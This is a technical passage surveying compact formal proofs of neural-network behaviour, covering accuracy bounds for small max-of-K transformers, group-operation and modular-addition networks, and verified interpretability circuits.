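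Nobody has to trust the explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe the verifier as a program V that receives the weights and an explanation and returns a number, such that

V(weights, explanation) ≤ true accuracy

for every explanation, true or false. A program that always returns 0 meets this requirement, and so does one that ignores the explanation, runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. With a good explanation, the verifier can return a high number after little computation. A false explanation may produce a useless bound but never a wrong one.

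### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues' networks read a list of K numbers, each from 0 to 63, and have to output the largest. This task has a short complete functional specification:

for every list t and every n ≠ max(t): score(max(t)) > score(n).

In the main experiment K is 4, so there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The team trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on fewer than 2.5% of the lists. On average the networks were right on 99.92% of all lists. A network that makes even one mistake violates the specification, and an ordinary verifier would only return a counterexample. The team therefore proved lower bounds on accuracy, without sampling. A bound of 95% guarantees that the network gives the right answer for at least 95% of the lists.

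The transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no ordinary hidden neurons. Its weights combine into three tables, each with 64 rows and 64 columns. Let q be the last number in the list. Apart from small effects of the numbers' positions, the score for n is

score(n) = Σ_i w_i C[t_i, n] + D[q, n]

w_i = exp(A[q, t_i]) / Σ_j exp(A[q, t_j]).

Table A sets the weight w_i of each number in the list. Table C gives the scores each number contributes, and D adds a contribution that comes from the last number and bypasses the attention head.

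The trained tables have a simple structure. In A, raising a number by 1 raises its entry by 1.24 on average, almost regardless of q, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. In C, the rows for numbers above about 6 have their largest entry on the diagonal, so each of these numbers mostly raises its own score. The entries of D are small. The network thus gives most of the weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. All 151 networks work in much the same way.

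### Checking lists with at most three different numbers

The brute-force proof runs the network on every list. A much shorter one, which the team calls the cubic proof, starts from how far a wrong answer n leads the right answer m:

Σ_i w_i (C[t_i, n] − C[t_i, m]) + D[q, n] − D[q, m].

The network is right if this lead is negative for every n. Multiplying it by the denominator of the weights, which is positive, doesn't change its sign. The result is a sum with one separate term for each number in the list:

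g(t_i) = exp(A[q, t_i]) × (C[t_i, n] − C[t_i, m] + D[q, n] − D[q, m]).

For the list 7, 5, 2, 6, the sum is g(7) + g(5) + g(2) + g(6). If g(5) is at least g(2), replacing the 2 with another 5 can't lower the sum. So if the network is right on 7, 5, 5, 6, it is also right on the original list. If g(2) is larger, the same argument works with 7, 2, 2, 6. The verifier therefore needs to check only lists that contain the maximum, the last number and copies of at most one other number.

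If the order of the first three numbers doesn't matter, 760 cases replace the 10,000 lists of four numbers from 0 to 9, and 178,816 cases replace the 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. The cubic proof also computes the tables once and reuses them, so each case takes much less computation than running the network. But the proof has to allow for the worst-case position effects, so it certifies fewer lists than the network gets right.

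The saving grows quickly with K, because longer lists still need only three different numbers. For lists of 20, about 1.6 million cases replace 10^36 lists. Gross and colleagues trained further networks for longer lists and obtained these average results:

| K | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic proof | Accuracy bound, cubic proof | Accuracy bound, subcubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
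| 4 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 88.4% | 56.1% |

For K = 20, brute force would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

### Using the learned mechanism

The subcubic proofs in the last column avoid looping over combinations of three numbers. To see how the mechanism allows this, suppose that each number got exactly four times the weight of the number below it, that each number raised only its own score, by its weight, and that D were zero. In a list of four with maximum m, the highest score any other number could get would come from three copies of m − 1. Together they would get three quarters of m's weight, so m would always have the highest score. This one comparison would prove the network correct on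 every list, however large the vocabulary.

In the trained networks, the average ratio of 3.4 is also above 3, but the tables are irregular and the proof needs some slack. It therefore chooses a gap g and treats all numbers up to m − g as one group, using the worst table entries for that group. It counts every list with a number strictly between m − g and m as wrong. If g is the same for all lists of four, the proof can certify at most a share

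((65 − g)/64)^4

of them, which is 93.9% for a gap of 2 and 72.2% for a gap of 6. The actual proofs choose the gap separately for different cases.

Further proofs use the fact that the entries of table A hardly depend on q, so a single pattern that rises with t describes nearly all of the table. The table is close to rank one, with a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second largest of about 13. The verifier can work with this pattern and bound the remainder.

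The table below compares the main proofs for K = 4, where v is the vocabulary size (64) and d is the width of the network's internal vectors (32).

| Proof | Growth of the computation | Operations | Accuracy bound | What it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(K+1) K d | 2^47 | 99.92% | Nothing |
| Cubic | v³K² | 2^25 | 95.3% | The split into three tables, and the small effect of position |
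| Subcubic | v²K² + v²d | 2^21 | 70.2% | Larger numbers get more weight, almost regardless of q |
| Low-rank attention | v²K² + vd² + v²d | 2^22 | 67.5% | A is close to rank one |
| Quadratic attention | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 31.6% | The same, without multiplying out the remainder of A |

The term v²d remains in the last two rows because the team found no faster way to check the copying table C than to compute it in full. They had no simple description of how the weights produce the copying.

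### How small unexplained errors add up

The last proof in the table does badly because of how it bounds the remainder of A. The network stores four smaller matrices whose product is A, and computing A in full takes time proportional to v²d. To save that time, the verifier can write each matrix as a simple pattern plus a small error and then bound the effect of the errors.

Suppose an approximation leaves 100 errors of size 0.01, and the next matrix has 100 rows of 100 entries, each either 0.1 or −0.1. Each new error is then a sum of 100 terms of size 0.001. If the signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.01. But a proof that uses only the sizes of the errors and entries has to cover the case where all the terms have the same sign and the sum is 0.1. After three such matrices, the typical error is still about 0.01, but the proved limit is 10.

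When Gross and colleagues approximated each factor of A separately in this way, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. Multiplying the matrices out shows how the errors cancel, but it takes the time that the proof was meant to save. The team suspects that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case limits with heuristic estimates of the typical case, though the result would no longer be a proof.

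Some of this loss is avoidable. Suppose one part of a score contributes y and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but a proof that minimises each part separately gets 0 − 10 = −10. A proof that uses the fact that one part depends mainly on y can add that part's average for each y to the other part before minimising, so that the two cancel. This step raised the average bound of the subcubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

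### Group operations and networks with ordinary neurons

Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which gives 14,400 possible input pairs, and has to output the rearrangement produced by performing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, had proposed that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them, but did not explain how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication.

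Wu and colleagues found more structure in the weights. In their explanation, the neurons correspond to pairs of points from a small, symmetrical set, and each rearrangement permutes the points in that set. The verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network that has this structure exactly. Because of the symmetry, the correct answer's score in the idealised network leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough to find the margin. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. It counts a pair of inputs as correct if the margin is larger than this bound.

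The team trained 100 networks. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. For about half of the networks, the proven lower bound on accuracy was 0%. The team inspected those networks and found a real gap in the explanation, because many of them did not match it. For example, some lacked neurons for some pairs of points.

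An earlier explanation by Stander and colleagues gave a bound of 0% for every network. Its supporters had tested it by altering parts of a network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results still supported it. They caution that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning the informal explanation into a proof may itself have weakened the bound.

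Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers a and b and return the remainder after division by 59. Attention was fixed in these networks, which left most of the work to a layer of 512 ReLU neurons, known as an MLP layer. Earlier researchers had described this layer's inputs and outputs without explaining how it computes one from the other. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

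∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, c is a candidate answer and k is one of a few frequencies that the network has learned. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, and the sum of the rectangles approximates the integral.

This explanation gives an error bound that holds for all inputs. Once the linear half of the ReLU is set aside, the slope of the curve is at most 2 for all a, b and c. A neuron's rectangle is therefore off by at most 2r at a distance r from the point where the neuron samples the curve. Adding up these errors takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

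For the four frequencies in the main network, the proved limits on the error were 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The limits are too high because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and the team had no way to account for that without a lot of computation. The limits also apply only to the output of the MLP layer, so they don't establish how often the whole network is right.

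### Circuits with proved guarantees

Verification can also support interpretability. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces its behaviour when the other components are fixed at constant values, such as zero. Researchers usually test a circuit on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use α,β-CROWN to prove that the circuit f_C stays close to the network f throughout a region:

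for every z within ε of one of the chosen inputs: ‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ.

The verifier checks this in the same way that it checks whether two networks are equivalent. A second guarantee concerns the components outside the circuit. The circuit's input stays fixed while those components take any values they reach on some input in a region, and the circuit's output must again stay within δ of the network's.

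The search for a circuit works like Coarsen, the search for small activation patterns, but drops components instead of conditions on neurons. The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, traffic signs (GTSRB) and images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the rest. For each dataset the team built 100 circuits with samples and 100 with proofs of the first guarantee:

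| Dataset | Time per circuit, sampling | Sampled circuits that meet the guarantee | Components, sampling | Time per circuit, proof | Components, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 16.5 | 50 min | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 12.6 | 10 min | 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 28.9 | 17 min | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 5.8 | 3 min | 6.8 |

All the circuits built with proofs meet the guarantee by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits. The sampled circuits matched the network on the samples, but most of them fail somewhere in the region. The second guarantee took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit. When the team fixed the other components at zero or at their average values without a proof, between 33% and 63% of the circuits met this guarantee.

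Removing components one at a time doesn't always give the smallest circuit. Suppose three components compute x2, x1 and x1, and the network combines them with exclusive or. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is x2. Dropping either copy alone changes the output, so the search keeps both, even though dropping both would leave the output unchanged. This can't happen with activation patterns, where a necessary neuron stays necessary as others are removed. Hadad and colleagues prove that the same is true of circuits if the verifier checks both guarantees together, the second guarantee's region contains the first's, and any mixture of reachable component values also counts as reachable.

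Like an equivalence proof, a proved circuit doesn't show that the network is right. It could in principle shorten later proofs, although the experiments don't test this. If every score of the circuit is within δ of the network's, and the circuit's top score leads every other by more than 2δ, then the network gives the same label. But to find the circuit, the verifier has already analysed the full network many times over the same region, so using the circuit would save work overall only if engineers wanted to prove many further properties there.

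A formal "explanation" can also mean a set of inputs that is enough to guarantee a network's decision. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses bound propagation to find a set of pixels that, if held fixed, guarantees the label even when the other pixels change within set limits. Such a set shows which inputs matter for one decision, but it doesn't describe the mechanism that produces it.

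### Whether understanding makes verification scale

The best evidence that it does comes from increasing K, the length of the lists. Brute force takes exponentially longer as K increases, while the cubic proof's time grows with K² and its bound still averages above 88% for lists of 20. This is consistent with the NP-hardness of verification, which applies to methods that must work for every network.

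Most of that saving, however, requires little knowledge of what the networks learned. The argument that reduces every list to three numbers relies on the form of a one-layer attention-only transformer, so it works for any weights. The cubic proof's bound stays high because position matters little in the trained networks, which is the only finding about them that the proof uses. For K = 4, the cubic proof reduces the computation by a factor of about 4 million. The subcubic proof, which depends on how the trained networks weight the numbers, reduces it by a further factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 percentage points. The low-rank proof uses still more of the mechanism but takes no fewer operations at this size.

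It is clearer that understanding a network improves the bounds from proofs that need little computation. Adjusting for parts that cancel doubled the subcubic bound with almost no extra computation. Among proofs that approximate A by a single pattern, the bounds also tended to be tighter for networks whose table was closer to that pattern.

The comparisons are all with brute force, not with a branch-and-bound verifier, and the networks are tiny. Brute force checks the group-operation networks in about two seconds, and the modular-addition networks have only 3,481 possible inputs. An accuracy proof also needs a known right answer for every input, which these tasks have but recognising photographs lacks.

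The reported times also leave out the work of finding the explanation and turning it into a proof. Gross and colleagues designed 102 proof strategies for one kind of network and could reuse them on all 151 networks and on hundreds more with longer lists or a larger vocabulary, which spreads that work over many proofs. Reuse isn't guaranteed, since in the group-operation results the same explanation failed for about half of the networks trained on one task. Because the verifier is sound for any explanation, an untrusted program could propose candidates, but bad ones would still produce useless bounds.

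Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach can scale to larger models, and that the answer depends largely on whether interpretability itself scales. They present compact proofs mainly as a way to measure how well someone understands a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, support that narrower use. They compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, and judged compact proofs a promising approach. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs, so this isn't an independent endorsement.
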